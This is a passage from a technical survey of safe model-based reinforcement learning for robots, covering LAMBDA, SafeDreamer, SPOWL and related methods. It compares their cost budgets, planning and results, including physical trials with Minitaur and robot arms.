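This adds up to 12 million imagined steps for every real episode of 1,000 steps. The imagined sequences are short because errors accumulate as each prediction builds on the previous one. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* compares two models that both followed the true motion of a simulated quadruped for 32 steps. One model's predictions then collapsed, while the other's remained coherent for 160 steps.

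The model is a chain of differentiable functions, so the algorithm can calculate how a slightly different action now would change the estimated cost several steps later. SAC-Lagrangian gets this information only from its critics. LAMBDA weighs cost against reward with the augmented Lagrangian, the combination of a multiplier and a quadratic penalty that CAL later adopted.

### Results on six simulated tasks

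As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six Safety Gym tasks with a cost budget of 25 and five repetitions. The baselines were the on-policy methods PPO-Lagrangian, the similar TRPO-Lagrangian, and CPO. All three trained for 10 million steps, or 100 million with the quadruped Doggo. In the table, rewards are multiples of unconstrained PPO's reward. The last two columns give LAMBDA's cost per evaluation episode after training and its cost rate during training.

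| Simulated task | LAMBDA's steps | Reward, LAMBDA | Reward, PPO-Lagrangian | Final cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1 million | 1.08 | 0.24 | 11.2 | 0.034 |
| PointGoal2 | 1 million | 0.90 | 0.09 | 9.1 | 0.043 |
| CarGoal1 | 1 million | 1.28 | 0.26 | 23.1 | 0.036 |
| PointPush1 | 2 million | 0.20 | 0.19 | 21.4 | 0.017 |
| PointButton1 | 2 million | 0.29 | 0.06 | 21.7 | 0.038 |
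| DoggoGoal1 | 2 million | 5.40 | −0.89 | 11.4 | 0.046 |

LAMBDA ended within the budget on all six tasks, which none of the baselines did. It also had harder inputs than the baselines, which received simulated distance readings that pass through objects.

LAMBDA's average reward of 1.53 is less informative because it depends heavily on DoggoGoal1, where unconstrained PPO earned so little that any success is a large multiple of PPO's reward. Without that task, LAMBDA averages 0.75 and CPO 0.98, but CPO exceeded the budget on every task.

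LAMBDA did less well on cost rate, exceeding the budgeted 0.025 on every task except PointPush1. On the other five tasks, its final policies had 9 to 23 violations per episode, but the average over all of training was 34 to 46.

Yarden As and colleagues describe LAMBDA's cost rate as similar to the baselines'. It averaged 0.47 times that of unconstrained PPO, compared with 0.41 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.40 for TRPO-Lagrangian, and it was higher than PPO-Lagrangian's on five of the six tasks. Part of this difference probably arises because the baselines ran longer, so early violations weigh less in their cost rates.

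On PointPush1, the robot has to push a box to a goal. LAMBDA barely learned to do this, with or without the safety constraint. As et al. suspected that the box was hiding the goal from the camera. When they made the box partly transparent, LAMBDA solved the task within the budget, so the failure came from the robot's blocked view.

### Ablations and computing time

In further simulations, As and colleagues changed LAMBDA in three ways to see which parts matter. When they removed cost from the policy's loss, reward stayed about the same on PointGoal1, CarGoal1 and PointButton1, so keeping to the cost budget reduced LAMBDA's reward very little on these tasks.

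In another test, they kept the world model but replaced the policy with a planner, which searches for a good sequence of actions at every step and rejects those it predicts to be unsafe. The planner did much worse. It had no critics, so it ignored anything beyond its short horizon. When the goal was out of view, the planner often failed to find it, whereas LAMBDA's policy typically turned on the spot until the goal appeared.

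Replacing the highest of the five estimates with the average gave policies that were less safe and earned less reward, and this version failed to learn PointButton1. The test removed optimism and pessimism together, so it does not show how much each contributes.

LAMBDA needs few real steps but a lot of computing. Each update took about 0.5 seconds on one graphics processor from 2018. A run of one million steps took about 18 hours, roughly 14 of which went to updates. A robot taking 50 steps a second would move for only 5.6 hours in the same run, so it would spend most of its time waiting for the computer.

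LAMBDA does not guarantee safety during training, and As and colleagues call this an open problem. They suggest building knowledge of which states are unsafe into the model in advance, so that it would not have to learn this from real violations.

### Safe SLAC and MBPPO-Lagrangian

*Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) keeps the latent state but drops the imagined steps. Its method, Safe SLAC, is SAC-Lagrangian with a latent state in place of the camera image. The model learns to predict the next image, reward and cost, so the latent state must contain the information needed for those predictions. The actor and critics then learn from the replay buffer in the usual way.

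Safe SLAC sets λ from the measured cost of whole training episodes. Hogewind and colleagues first tried using the cost critic's predictions, but the critic was so biased that the policy never became safe. The robot first takes 60,000 random steps, or 20 minutes at 50 steps a second, to collect data for the model.

Hogewind and colleagues tested Safe SLAC on the same six simulated tasks, with three repetitions. They measured cost only in evaluation episodes, so their results do not show how many violations occurred in training. Safe SLAC earned more reward than LAMBDA on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. On PointGoal2, it needed about 40% more steps to match LAMBDA but kept improving afterwards. Hogewind and colleagues attribute this to LAMBDA's pessimism, which leaves part of the budget unused. With Doggo, Safe SLAC slightly exceeded the budget until they tripled the learning rate of λ. It made little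 progress on PointPush1. A million steps took Safe SLAC 10 hours and 14 minutes and LAMBDA 13 hours and 20 minutes on the same hardware.

MBPPO-Lagrangian instead uses the model as a source of data for PPO-Lagrangian. The algorithm can quickly generate a new batch by running the current policy in the learned model, so the robot doesn't have to move for every batch. Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021), in *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, tested a closely related method on simulated walking robots. The method matched the performance of model-free methods with 10 to 20 times fewer real samples and satisfied the constraints about as well. They also point out that the algorithm needs accurate cost estimates to determine whether a policy meets its budget, but the model's errors accumulate with every imagined step.

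### Successors that aim for safety during training

The ETH Zurich group that developed LAMBDA has since published several methods meant to stay within the budget throughout training. Each starts with something LAMBDA doesn't need, such as a safe policy or a large dataset.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) splits training into two phases. In the first, the robot ignores its task and seeks out states on which an ensemble of models disagrees, as long as the predicted cost stays within a limit. The algorithm estimates this cost pessimistically by adding a margin wherever the models disagree. New data reduce the disagreement, so more policies come within the limit. In the second phase, the policy maximises reward under the same limit.

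ActSafe also replaces the augmented Lagrangian with a logarithmic barrier, a penalty proportional to

$$-\log\big(d - J_c\big)$$

With a budget of 25, this expression is −2.3 at a cost of 15, 0 at a cost of 24 and 2.3 at a cost of 24.9, and it grows without limit as the cost approaches 25. The barrier therefore penalizes rising costs before the policy exceeds the budget, unlike an ordinary multiplier. It is undefined above the budget, so training has to start with a cost below 25.

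The proof that ActSafe is safe assumes an initial set of safe policies. The simulated tests with camera images had no such set. Instead, every method had a 200,000-step warm-up in which unsafe behaviour carried no penalty. This is only 4% of the 5 million training steps, but on a robot it would mean more than an hour of motion.

After the warm-up, ActSafe violated the constraint much less than LAMBDA and earned slightly less reward. These figures describe successive policies during training, because As, Sukhija and colleagues estimated cost from 50 sampled episodes at regular intervals. When they put LAMBDA's augmented Lagrangian back into ActSafe, the policy exceeded its budget during training despite the same warm-up. LAMBDA's excess cost during training may therefore come as much from how it enforces the budget as from errors in its world model.

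Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a cautious policy that comes from a simulator or from stored data. Their method, SOOPER, checks each action before the robot carries it out:

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t, a_t) < d$$

Here *c*<sub><t</sub> is the discounted cost so far in the episode, and *Q*<sub>c</sub> is a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the cautious policy takes over after this action. Suppose the budget is 2.5 and the cost so far is 1.5. If the discounted estimate is 0.8, the total is 2.3 and the robot takes the proposed action. If it is 1.2, the total is 2.7 and the cautious policy chooses the action instead.

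Inside the model, an imagined sequence ends whenever the cautious policy would take over, and the learner receives the reward the cautious policy would be expected to earn from there. The learner can therefore do better only by finding sequences with higher reward that pass the check. SOOPER needs no Lagrange multiplier, because the check enforces the budget.

On five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues recorded the highest average cost of any policy during training, and SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five. But the safe start can require a lot of data. In another simulated test, the cautious starting policy was learned from 2 million stored steps of PointGoal1, twice as many as LAMBDA used to learn that task from scratch. The training cost doesn't include any violations in those stored steps.

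SBSRL (sampling-based safe reinforcement learning) requires the policy to stay within the budget in every sampled model. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents it as an alternative to earlier approximations of the worst case, including LAMBDA's. In principle, this requirement is equivalent to LAMBDA's limit on the highest cost across five sampled models, since the highest cost is within the budget exactly when all five are. But LAMBDA trains one cost critic for all its models, while SBSRL conditions its critic on the model, so the critic can estimate the long-term cost in each model separately.

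SBSRL also does not use optimism. Its policy maximises the reward predicted by the average model, and a further constraint requires the policy's path to contain a minimum amount of model uncertainty. The robot therefore explores only when the most rewarding policy would yield too little new information.

The safety proof for SBSRL assumes a reasonably accurate initial model and at least one safe policy. It covers Gaussian processes, a type of statistical model suited to small problems, but not neural networks. On two simulated tasks where a robot swings up a pole, the Gaussian-process version stayed within its limit in every episode, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit on both tasks.

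Vignola and colleagues then tested the neural version with five models on five larger simulated tasks, with 25 runs each. It first trained on stored data, which could come from an unsafe policy, and then stayed within the budget throughout training with new interaction. SOOPER and SBSRL have also trained on a physical race car.

### Where model uncertainty misses the danger

These methods treat disagreement between models as a sign of uncertainty, but that sign can fail with camera images. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied ensembles of recurrent state-space models and found that disagreement reflects the error in a single prediction, but does not reliably reflect the error that builds up over a long imagined sequence. Imagined sequences tend to drift towards latent states that are common in the training data, where the models agree even though the real robot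 would be somewhere else. For example, an imagined drive into an unknown room might turn into a drive along a familiar corridor.

This applies directly to ActSafe, which uses such ensembles for its camera-based tasks. LAMBDA uses the same type of model with SWAG, so it probably has the same weakness, although its imagined sequences of 15 steps leave less time for drift. SOOPER and SBSRL mostly predict measured quantities such as position and speed, and Berger and colleagues note that ensembles have worked well for these. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) argues more broadly that existing uncertainty estimates for world models derive from the model's own prediction and therefore stay low for precisely the situations missing from its training data.

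Even an accurate measure of uncertainty does not measure danger. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) tested planning with four types of world model and found that penalizing uncertain dynamics raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%. The correlation between uncertainty and risk was below 0.15. A model's predictions may be uncertain for a loose rug and quite certain for a wall, so a robot penalized for uncertainty may avoid the rug and pass closer to the wall.

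Wang's result is a more serious problem for ActSafe and SOOPER than for LAMBDA, because ActSafe and SOOPER add uncertainty about the next state to the cost. LAMBDA and SBSRL compare the costs their models predict, so disagreement between the models about the rug makes them more cautious only if at least one model predicts that the rug leads to a violation.

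## SafeDreamer: planning and policy training with predicted costs

LAMBDA simulates future steps only between episodes, to train its policy. During an episode, the policy turns the current latent state into an action without predicting where that action leads. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) also uses a world model to choose actions during the episode. Two versions of the method simulate hundreds of possible futures before each action and choose one with a low predicted cost. A third version trains a policy in advance on simulated steps, much as LAMBDA does. Huang and colleagues call the first approach online planning and the second background planning.

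SafeDreamer takes its world model from DreamerV3, a general-purpose algorithm from 2023. The model predicts reward and cost from a latent state, as LAMBDA's does. SafeDreamer trains a single model instead of comparing several plausible versions, so it adds no margin for the model's uncertainty.

### Constrained cross-entropy planning

The planner is a form of the constrained cross-entropy method from Wen and Topcu's 2018 paper, *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their premise is that a slightly lower reward is usually acceptable, but a slight breach of a safety limit may not be. Their algorithm samples many policies, keeps the best and samples again near those. If enough policies meet the constraint, it keeps the ones with the highest reward among those that do. Otherwise, it keeps the ones closest to meeting it. Earlier methods of this type discarded every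 sample that broke the constraint, so they had nothing to work with if every sample did.

SafeDreamer applies the same rule to sequences of actions, as *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had done before it. Each decision involves these steps:

1. The planner draws 500 sequences of 15 actions from a bell curve, and an actor trained only for reward proposes another 25.
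2. The world model predicts the reward and cost of each sequence.
3. The planner scales the predicted cost up to a full episode and compares it with the budget.
4. If enough sequences are within the budget, the planner ranks those by reward. If not, it ranks all the sequences by cost, lowest first.
5. It fits a new bell curve to the top sequences and starts again, for six rounds in total.

The planner then samples one action sequence from the final distribution. The robot executes the first action, and planning starts again from the new state.

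The budget check in the third step is

$$\frac{L}{H}\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k\,\hat{c}_{t+k} \;<\; d$$

where ĉ is the predicted cost of a step, *H* is the planning horizon of 15 steps and *L* is the length of an episode. Huang and colleagues set the budget *d* to 2 violations per episode instead of the usual 25. With episodes of 1,000 steps, a sequence passes only if its predicted costs add up to less than about 0.03. One predicted violation in 15 steps scales up to 67 per episode, so it would fail even with a budget of 25.

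### An example with four sequences

Suppose the planner has only four candidates, needs at least two within the cost budget of 2, and keeps the best two. The table shows only the first steering angle of each sequence. The long-term cost in the last column includes the cost critic's prediction for steps after the first 15.

| Sequence | Steering | Reward | Cost in 15 steps | Scaled to an episode | Long-term cost |
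|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: through a hazard zone | 0° | 12 | 3.00 | 200 | 23 |
| B: past it, towards more hazards | 10° | 10 | 0.02 | 1.3 | 20 |
| C: a detour | 30° | 8 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 2 |
| D: a slow, wide detour | 40° | 4 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |

A is over the budget and drops out. Of the other three, B and C have the highest rewards. Their steering angles have a mean of 20° and a standard deviation of 10°, so most sequences in the next round start between 10° and 30°.

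If the robot were already inside the hazard zone, the four costs might be 5, 3, 2 and 4. No sequence would pass, and the planner would keep B and C because their costs are lowest, whatever their rewards. The robot would then carry out a plan that SafeDreamer's model predicts to be unsafe, instead of stopping. According to *Towards Safe World Models*, evaluations of planners should always report what happens when no candidate is safe.

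The planner never checks the sequence it finally draws. If one good sequence passes a pillar on the left and another passes it on the right, their average leads into the pillar. Later rounds usually correct this because sequences near the average have a high predicted cost, but nothing corrects the average from the last round.

### What the cost critic adds

B passes the budget check because its hazards lie beyond the 15 steps that the model imagines. Only the cost critic *V*<sub>c</sub> can predict them. SafeDreamer combines its predictions with those of the cost model, working backwards from the end of the sequence:

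$$C_t = \hat{c}_t + \gamma\big((1-\omega)\,V_c(s_{t+1}) + \omega\, C_{t+1}\big), \qquad C_H = V_c(s_H)$$

The weight ω is 0.95, so the estimate relies mostly on the predicted steps until they end, and then on the critic.

The cost model and the critic make different kinds of error. The cost model learns from recorded violations which latent states are unsafe. Its predictions fail if the latent state lacks the relevant detail or the imagined states have drifted from reality. The critic has bootstrapping errors, as in SAC-Lagrangian. Huang and colleagues left the critic out of the budget check so that these errors would not determine which sequences count as safe.

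This makes the check very sensitive to errors in the cost model. If the model predicts a cost of 0.003 for every step, even in open space, each sequence's cost scales up to 3 violations per episode. Every sequence then fails the check, and the planner ignores reward. If the model predicts too little cost, a sequence that leads to a collision can pass.

One baseline in the paper shows the effect of a short horizon without model errors, because it plans with the simulator itself. It has no critics and also looks only 15 steps ahead. It struggled to stay safe on PointGoal2 and PointButton1, where obstacles are dense or moving. Using 150 sequences instead of 500 may also have hurt it, but the result agrees with the test by As and colleagues in which a planner without critics did much worse than LAMBDA's policy.

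### Where the multiplier enters

The three variants differ in how they use the Lagrange multiplier λ.

**OSRP** (online safety-reward planning), the planner described so far, has no multiplier and uses only reward to rank the sequences that pass the check.

**OSRP-Lag** ranks the passing sequences by reward minus λ times long-term cost. With λ = 0.5, the scores in the example are 0 for B, 7 for C and 4 for D. The planner now keeps C and D, and the mean steering angle moves to 35°. The PID rule of Stooke and colleagues adjusts λ using the measured cost of real episodes, up to a maximum of 0.75. The critic can change the order of the sequences that pass, but a sequence that has failed stays excluded.

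Like LAMBDA, **BSRP-Lag** (background safety-reward planning) trains an actor on imagined rollouts of 15 steps instead of planning while the robot moves. λ enters the actor's loss through the augmented Lagrangian. Because λ depends on predicted cost, underestimating the cost also weakens the penalty, whereas in OSRP-Lag real collisions would still raise λ.

### Final costs near zero

The main tests used five simulated Safety-Gymnasium tasks with camera images: PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointPush1, PointButton1 and CarGoal1. All methods received a forward and a rear view, which removes some of the blind spots in LAMBDA's original tests. After 2 million steps, BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, and its evaluation cost was 94.3% lower. An earlier draft of the paper, which used a race car instead of the Car robot, gives a reduction of 90.5%.

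BSRP-Lag lacks LAMBDA's pessimism about uncertain models, so this pessimism does not seem necessary for a low final cost on these tasks. The improvement may come largely from DreamerV3. Huang and colleagues attribute LAMBDA's higher costs to inaccuracies in its older world model.

SafeDreamer also tested BSRP-Lag in other simulators. In a racing game where each step with a skidding wheel counts as a violation, unconstrained DreamerV3 averaged 580 violations per episode, while BSRP-Lag averaged 0.04 with only 1.5% less reward. On a Formula One track, BSRP-Lag reduced the cost from 56.4 to 0.43, but the reward was about a fifth lower. In simulated traffic, the car reached its destination in all ten test episodes, with an average of 2.2 violations.

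In Safety-Gymnasium, the robot starts each episode in a safe place, so it can reach zero cost by standing still. A final cost near zero is therefore impressive only if the reward is also high. When Huang and colleagues lowered the cost budget on PointGoal1, both cost and reward fell.

### Costs during training

"Nearly zero" refers to the final policies, which Huang and colleagues evaluated in ten episodes with learning switched off. They measured the cost rate during training separately. In the earlier draft, OSRP-Lag's cost rate was 33.3% lower than OSRP's and 30.4% lower than BSRP-Lag's. So the multiplier made the planner safer during training, and planning was safer than acting on a trained policy only when it used the multiplier.

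These percentages do not show how many violations there were. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) compares SafeDreamer with its own method, SPOWL, and gives absolute figures for both. All methods trained for 5 million simulated steps and received distance readings and measurements of the robot's own motion instead of images. The table lists reward, final cost per episode and violations per 1,000 training steps (the cost rate multiplied by 1,000).

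| Simulated task | SPOWL | SafeDreamer | PPO-Lagrangian, budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.9 / 1.5 / 13.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 / 16.0 | 8.5 / 13.5 / 22.2 |
| PointGoal2 | 13.7 / 4.8 / 28.0 | 5.2 / 0 / 22.1 | 1.8 / 35.9 / 39.7 |
| PointPush1 | 18.7 / 1.8 / 10.3 | 12.5 / 7.3 / 7.1 | 1.5 / 33.5 / 12.3 |
| PointButton1 | 10.0 / 5.4 / 26.9 | 0.1 / 0.3 / 15.9 | 0.2 / 43.7 / 39.5 |
| CarGoal1 | 31.3 / 1.0 / 11.3 | 6.6 / 0 / 12.7 | 3.5 / 7.5 / 21.4 |
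| DoggoGoal1 | 19.0 / 0.3 / 28.6 | 1.1 / 0 / 26.0 | 0 / 0 / 24.9 |
| AntGoal1 | 38.9 / 2.0 / 27.5 | 0.2 / 0 / 21.8 | 0.2 / 0 / 22.0 |

On CarGoal1, SafeDreamer's final policy had no violations in evaluation, but about 63,500 violations occurred during training. On DoggoGoal1, SafeDreamer averaged 26 violations per 1,000 steps while learning almost nothing, so a robot that makes no progress is not necessarily safe during training.

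SafeDreamer earned less reward than SPOWL on every task, and on PointGoal1 and PointPush1 its final cost was well above the budget of 2 that Huang and colleagues used. It failed with the four-legged Ant partly for a technical reason: SafeDreamer needs episodes longer than 16 steps, and Ant episodes can end sooner. The paper states that model-free methods learned the Ant and Doggo tasks, but in its results they all earned zero reward on Doggo and at most 5.1 on Ant.

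SPOWL's advantage over SafeDreamer is in reward, since its cost rate was lower on only two of the seven tasks, PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. Both methods had a lower cost rate than CVPO on every task, though CVPO's budget of 25 allowed it more violations.

### How SPOWL replaces the fixed budget check

SPOWL also combines a planner with a policy trained by the augmented Lagrangian, but its planner plans only three steps ahead and has no fixed cost threshold. Fixed thresholds had worked poorly in experiments. When the planner included the critic's long-term cost estimate, predicted costs were high early in training because the policy was still unsafe, so few plans met the threshold and the robot hardly explored. Raising the threshold caused a steep rise in violations. When the planner counted only the costs of the next three steps, it detected hazards too late. A threshold of 1 would have allowed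 about 70 violations in a 200-step episode, and thresholds low enough to prevent this greatly reduced the robot's reward.

SPOWL therefore compares each plan with several sequences proposed by its own policy, using their average reward and cost as thresholds. If these averages are 8 and 1.2, a plan with a reward of 9 and a cost of 1.0 is acceptable, but one with a reward of 12 and a cost of 1.5 is not. The cost threshold falls as the policy becomes safer.

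In a second check before the robot moves, the critics compare the planned action with the policy's action. The robot takes the planned action only if they predict at least as much reward and no more cost for it. Planned actions passed this check more than 60% of the time. Planning alone did well with the Point robot, whose motion is easy to predict. On Doggo, the policy alone learned much faster than planning alone. Planning had a lower cost rate on Doggo at first, but only because the robot could not yet control its body well enough to go anywhere.

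The policy sets the threshold, so when an untrained policy proposes dangerous action sequences, a plan that is only slightly less dangerous passes. The paper acknowledges that violations may occur early in training and leaves this problem for future work.

### Hazards that the model does not represent

A planner can avoid only the hazards its model represents. When Huang and colleagues stopped training the model to reconstruct camera images, reward rose more slowly and the cost did not fall. Giving unsafe steps more weight in the cost model's training helped, as did a larger latent state on PointGoal2. In SPOWL, by contrast, adding reconstruction lowered reward and did not improve safety. The difference in inputs may explain this, since SPOWL's distance readings already give the locations of hazards, while a small vase takes up only a few of the thousands of pixels in a camera image.

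Learning to reconstruct observations cannot help a world model predict a danger that the observations don't show. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested this on a physical robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. A Dreamer world model was trained on 180 recorded motions, then used to train a safety filter meant to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72°C. With only an ordinary camera, the filter failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials. With an added infrared camera, it prevented overheating in every trial.

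The usual accuracy measure would have hidden much of this problem. A simple classifier using the ordinary image correctly identified whether the wax was too hot 87% of the time, but its accuracy was only 63% when safe and unsafe cases counted equally, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

In their second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle full of rice. The camera could show a spill once it had happened, but not whether the bottle was full. The camera-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake only once in 50 trials. For the wax, Kim and colleagues found that infrared images can help even if they are available only during training, because the model learns to keep whatever traces of temperature the ordinary image contains. The resulting controllers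 were safer but more cautious.

The cost signal can also leave out dangers. *Towards Safe World Models* notes that a cost that covers only collisions may leave out excessive force, dropped objects or coming too close to a person. A planner will not avoid these dangers if their recorded cost is zero.

### Planning time

Unlike a simulated robot, a real one keeps moving while the planner computes. With SafeDreamer's settings, each decision requires six rounds of 525 imagined sequences, each 15 steps long, for a total of 47,250 steps. A graphics processor can run the 525 sequences in parallel, but the steps and rounds have to run one after another, which makes 90 consecutive model predictions. At 50 decisions a second, each prediction would have to take less than 0.22 milliseconds.

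SafeDreamer's simulated robots repeat each action for four steps, which would allow four times as long for each prediction, but the robot would then react to new images only every 80 milliseconds. Huang and colleagues developed BSRP-Lag partly because planning is slow. Its actor chooses actions without a search, but it does not check each action before taking it and, judging by the cost rates, is somewhat less safe during training. All their experiments were in simulation, so they did not test whether OSRP-Lag can keep up with a physical robot.

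### Safe planning in 2026

Several methods from 2026 address the length of imagined sequences or the errors in them. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) describes SafeDreamer as state of the art on short tasks but argues that a single policy struggles with long ones. Its method, ITES, comes from the group that developed SPOWL and uses two policies. One sets nearby subgoals that a cost model predicts to be safe, and the other learns to reach them. The second policy is trained on imagined sequences of random length, with a penalty for danger only at the last step. Adding up the cost of every imagined step made training less stable and less safe, which Gorbov and colleagues attribute partly to errors that accumulate in the model. ITES was tested in simulation and starts with 30,000 random steps, with no protection against violations.

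*SafeDojo* (2026) extends background training to vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Its world model generates video of what would happen after a series of actions. The policy trains entirely in this video, using separate estimates of reward and cost and a Lagrange multiplier that weights cost against reward. No robot has to carry out these training attempts, but the policy can still learn to exploit errors in the video model.

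The planner in *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) explicitly allows for such mistakes. It surrounds the planned path with a tube of possible deviations and looks for a plan that stays safe throughout the tube. This gives a probabilistic assurance of safety, which depends on whether the tube is wide enough for the errors that occur. SafeDreamer checks only the predicted path.

Another option is to measure the model's errors while the robot moves. *When World Models Lie* (2026) does this by comparing the latent state the model predicted with the one computed from the next observation. If they differ, the method lowers its estimate of how safe the situation is and switches to a fallback action sooner. The hardware tests replayed recorded motions of a robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. A Dreamer model had learned the task from 350 successful and 150 failed attempts.

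When the camera images were out of date, an alternative method based on model uncertainty responded too weakly. The predictions were wrong but still looked like the training data, so the estimated uncertainty stayed low. Comparing predictions with observations exposed the error, and the fallback started before the tomato left the pan. This comparison helps only if the error shows up early enough for the robot to react and the fallback itself is safe.

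## What happened when robots were trained with these methods

Few physical robots have learned with a Lagrange multiplier on cost, and the published accounts of the main trials do not give the number of constraint violations. They mostly cover training time, how often a person had to help and how well the finished policy worked. The most detailed accounts concern Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with two motors in each leg.

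### Minitaur without a safety constraint

The first trial used plain soft actor-critic. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) started with an untrained network and let the robot practise on flat ground, without simulated data. After 160,000 control steps, spread over about 400 attempts and two hours, the robot walked at 0.32 metres a second.

The training had no cost budget. The reward included fixed penalties for a large roll angle and for folding the front legs under the body, which were the common ways to fail. An attempt could last up to 500 steps, or ten seconds, and ended early if the robot fell. Attempts averaged about 400 steps, so some must have ended early, but the paper does not report the number of falls. A person had to reset the robot whenever it fell or ran out of floor, and Ha and colleagues later put the number of these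 interventions in the hundreds. Haarnoja and colleagues considered the manual resets and the lack of a safety layer two of the most critical remaining problems, and they did not expect to train larger robots without a safety layer.

The trial also introduced the automatic entropy weight α that SAC-Lagrangian uses. Setting this weight by hand would have required many more runs. In simulation, Minitaur needed a reward scale about a hundred times larger than the standard benchmark robots did, so settings from those benchmarks would have helped little.

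### Minitaur with limits on tilt

Two years later, Ha and colleagues trained the same type of robot with SAC-Lagrangian, again from scratch and only on hardware. The constraint limited the torso's pitch and roll. Training ran two gradient steps per control step while the robot moved.

A scheduler kept the robot inside the training area. The robot learned at least two tasks at once, such as walking forward and walking backward, each with its own policy, critics, replay buffer and multiplier. Before each attempt, the scheduler chose walking forward if the centre of the area was in front of the robot and walking backward if it was behind. Strictly alternating the tasks would not have worked, because one gait may improve faster than the other and carry the robot away. If the robot still came close to the edge, the attempt ended early. In that case, the critics' estimates still included the reward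 the robot could have earned by continuing, so the critics did not learn to treat the edge like a fall.

After a fall, a hand-designed controller made the robot stand back up, which took more than 12 seconds, longer than the attempt. A filter removed rapid changes from the motor commands, since random exploration produces jerky movements that wear out motors. The robot's power and data cables hung from an overhead rod because the robot had kept getting tangled in them.

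| Surface | Training area | Training steps | Time | Manual resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 5 × 2 m | about 60,000 per policy | 1.5 hours | 0, 0 and 2 in three runs |
| Soft mattress | 1.85 × 1.3 m | 200,000 | 5.5 hours | 20 to 30 |
| Doormats with crevices | 2.4 × 2.4 m | 150,000 | 4.5 hours | 20 to 30 |

All these runs produced a forward and a backward gait. In the one flat-ground run that needed help, the robot had got stuck in a corner. In another flat-ground experiment, the robot learned four policies in 320,000 steps, including left and right turns, and could then turn a full circle on the spot within ten seconds. A policy trained on flat ground could not walk on the mattress or the doormats. Both surfaces are difficult to simulate, which is one reason to train on a real robot.

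### What the scheduler and the multiplier achieved

The robot could fall many times in a run without manual resets, because the stand-up controller got it back on its feet. Ha and colleagues did not report how often it fell, but their figures give a rough upper limit. On flat ground, training two policies for 60,000 steps each took 40 minutes of motion at 50 steps a second. The remaining 50 minutes leave room for at most 250 resets of 12 seconds, so the robot cannot have fallen much more than 250 times and may have fallen far fewer.

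Because the scheduler, the stand-up controller and more frequent updates were introduced along with the multiplier, the comparison with the 2018 trial cannot isolate the multiplier's effect. Ha and colleagues therefore tested the scheduler and the multiplier separately in simulation, with five repetitions. With the scheduler, the robot left the training area 5% to 10% as often as a robot that learned a single task. With the multiplier, it fell about 40 times while learning to walk, compared with over 100 for SAC without any safety term.

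The second comparison slightly overstates the multiplier's benefit, because the 2018 robot did have penalties for unsafe postures. The best fixed penalty led to even fewer falls with similar reward, but one a hundred times heavier hurt learning. Finding the right weight would have taken many extra runs on the robot.

The scheduler and the stand-up controller are probably the main reasons manual resets dropped. Without that controller, even 40 falls would have required 40 manual resets. Ha and colleagues attribute the extra resets on the mattress and doormats largely to the smaller training areas, which also have little to do with tilt.

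### A robot arm that had to keep a cube in view

In 2019, Bohez and colleagues trained a real Sawyer arm to move a cube covered in visual markers to random positions. Several obstacles partly blocked a camera's view of the cube, and the constraint was that at least one marker had to stay visible 95% of the time. An episode had 600 steps, so the cube could be hidden for 30 of them without violating the constraint. The policy received only a signal for whether the cube was visible, not the camera image, so it had to learn by trial and error where the obstacles blocked the view. The obstacles therefore stayed in the same place throughout training.

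The multiplier λ started at its maximum, so at first the arm learned almost nothing except how to keep the cube visible. It met the 95% limit after about 200 training steps. The weight then shifted until reaching the target counted for about 80% and visibility for 20%, and the arm performed best after about 2,500 steps. SAC-Lagrangian usually learns in the opposite order, with λ starting near zero and the policy first learning to earn reward.

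This trial can't show whether a high starting weight makes training safer, because losing sight of a cube does no damage and there was no second run with a low starting weight. The paper doesn't report the total number of violations or define a "training step". If a step were one movement command, 2,500 steps would take about two minutes at the arm's 20 commands a second. That is roughly four episodes, which seems far too few.

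### Meta SAC-Lag and the coffee cup

In *Meta SAC-Lag*, Honari, Soufi Enayati and colleagues (2024) trained a Kinova Gen3 arm to carry a mug of coffee to another cup and pour. Both collisions and spills counted as violations. Their method is SAC-Lagrangian with a cost budget that the algorithm adjusts itself, so that the user doesn't have to choose one. A poor choice can ruin training, and each new attempt puts the robot at risk again.

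In each cycle, the algorithm first updates λ and the policy as usual. It then takes a new batch of data and calculates how a slightly different budget would have changed the updated policy. Honari (2024), in *Meta-Optimization in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derives the resulting rule, which in simplified form is

$$d \leftarrow d + k\,\nabla Q_c \cdot \big(\lambda \nabla Q_c - \nabla Q_r\big)$$

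Here *d* is the budget, *k* is a small positive number, and ∇ denotes how predicted cost or reward changes with the policy's parameters. Suppose the policy has only one parameter, and raising it by one unit adds 3 to the reward and 1 to the cost. With λ = 2, the bracket is 2 − 3 = −1 and the budget falls, which raises λ. With λ = 4, the bracket is +1 and the budget rises. The algorithm therefore lowers the budget when a change that makes the robot less safe would add more reward than penalty.

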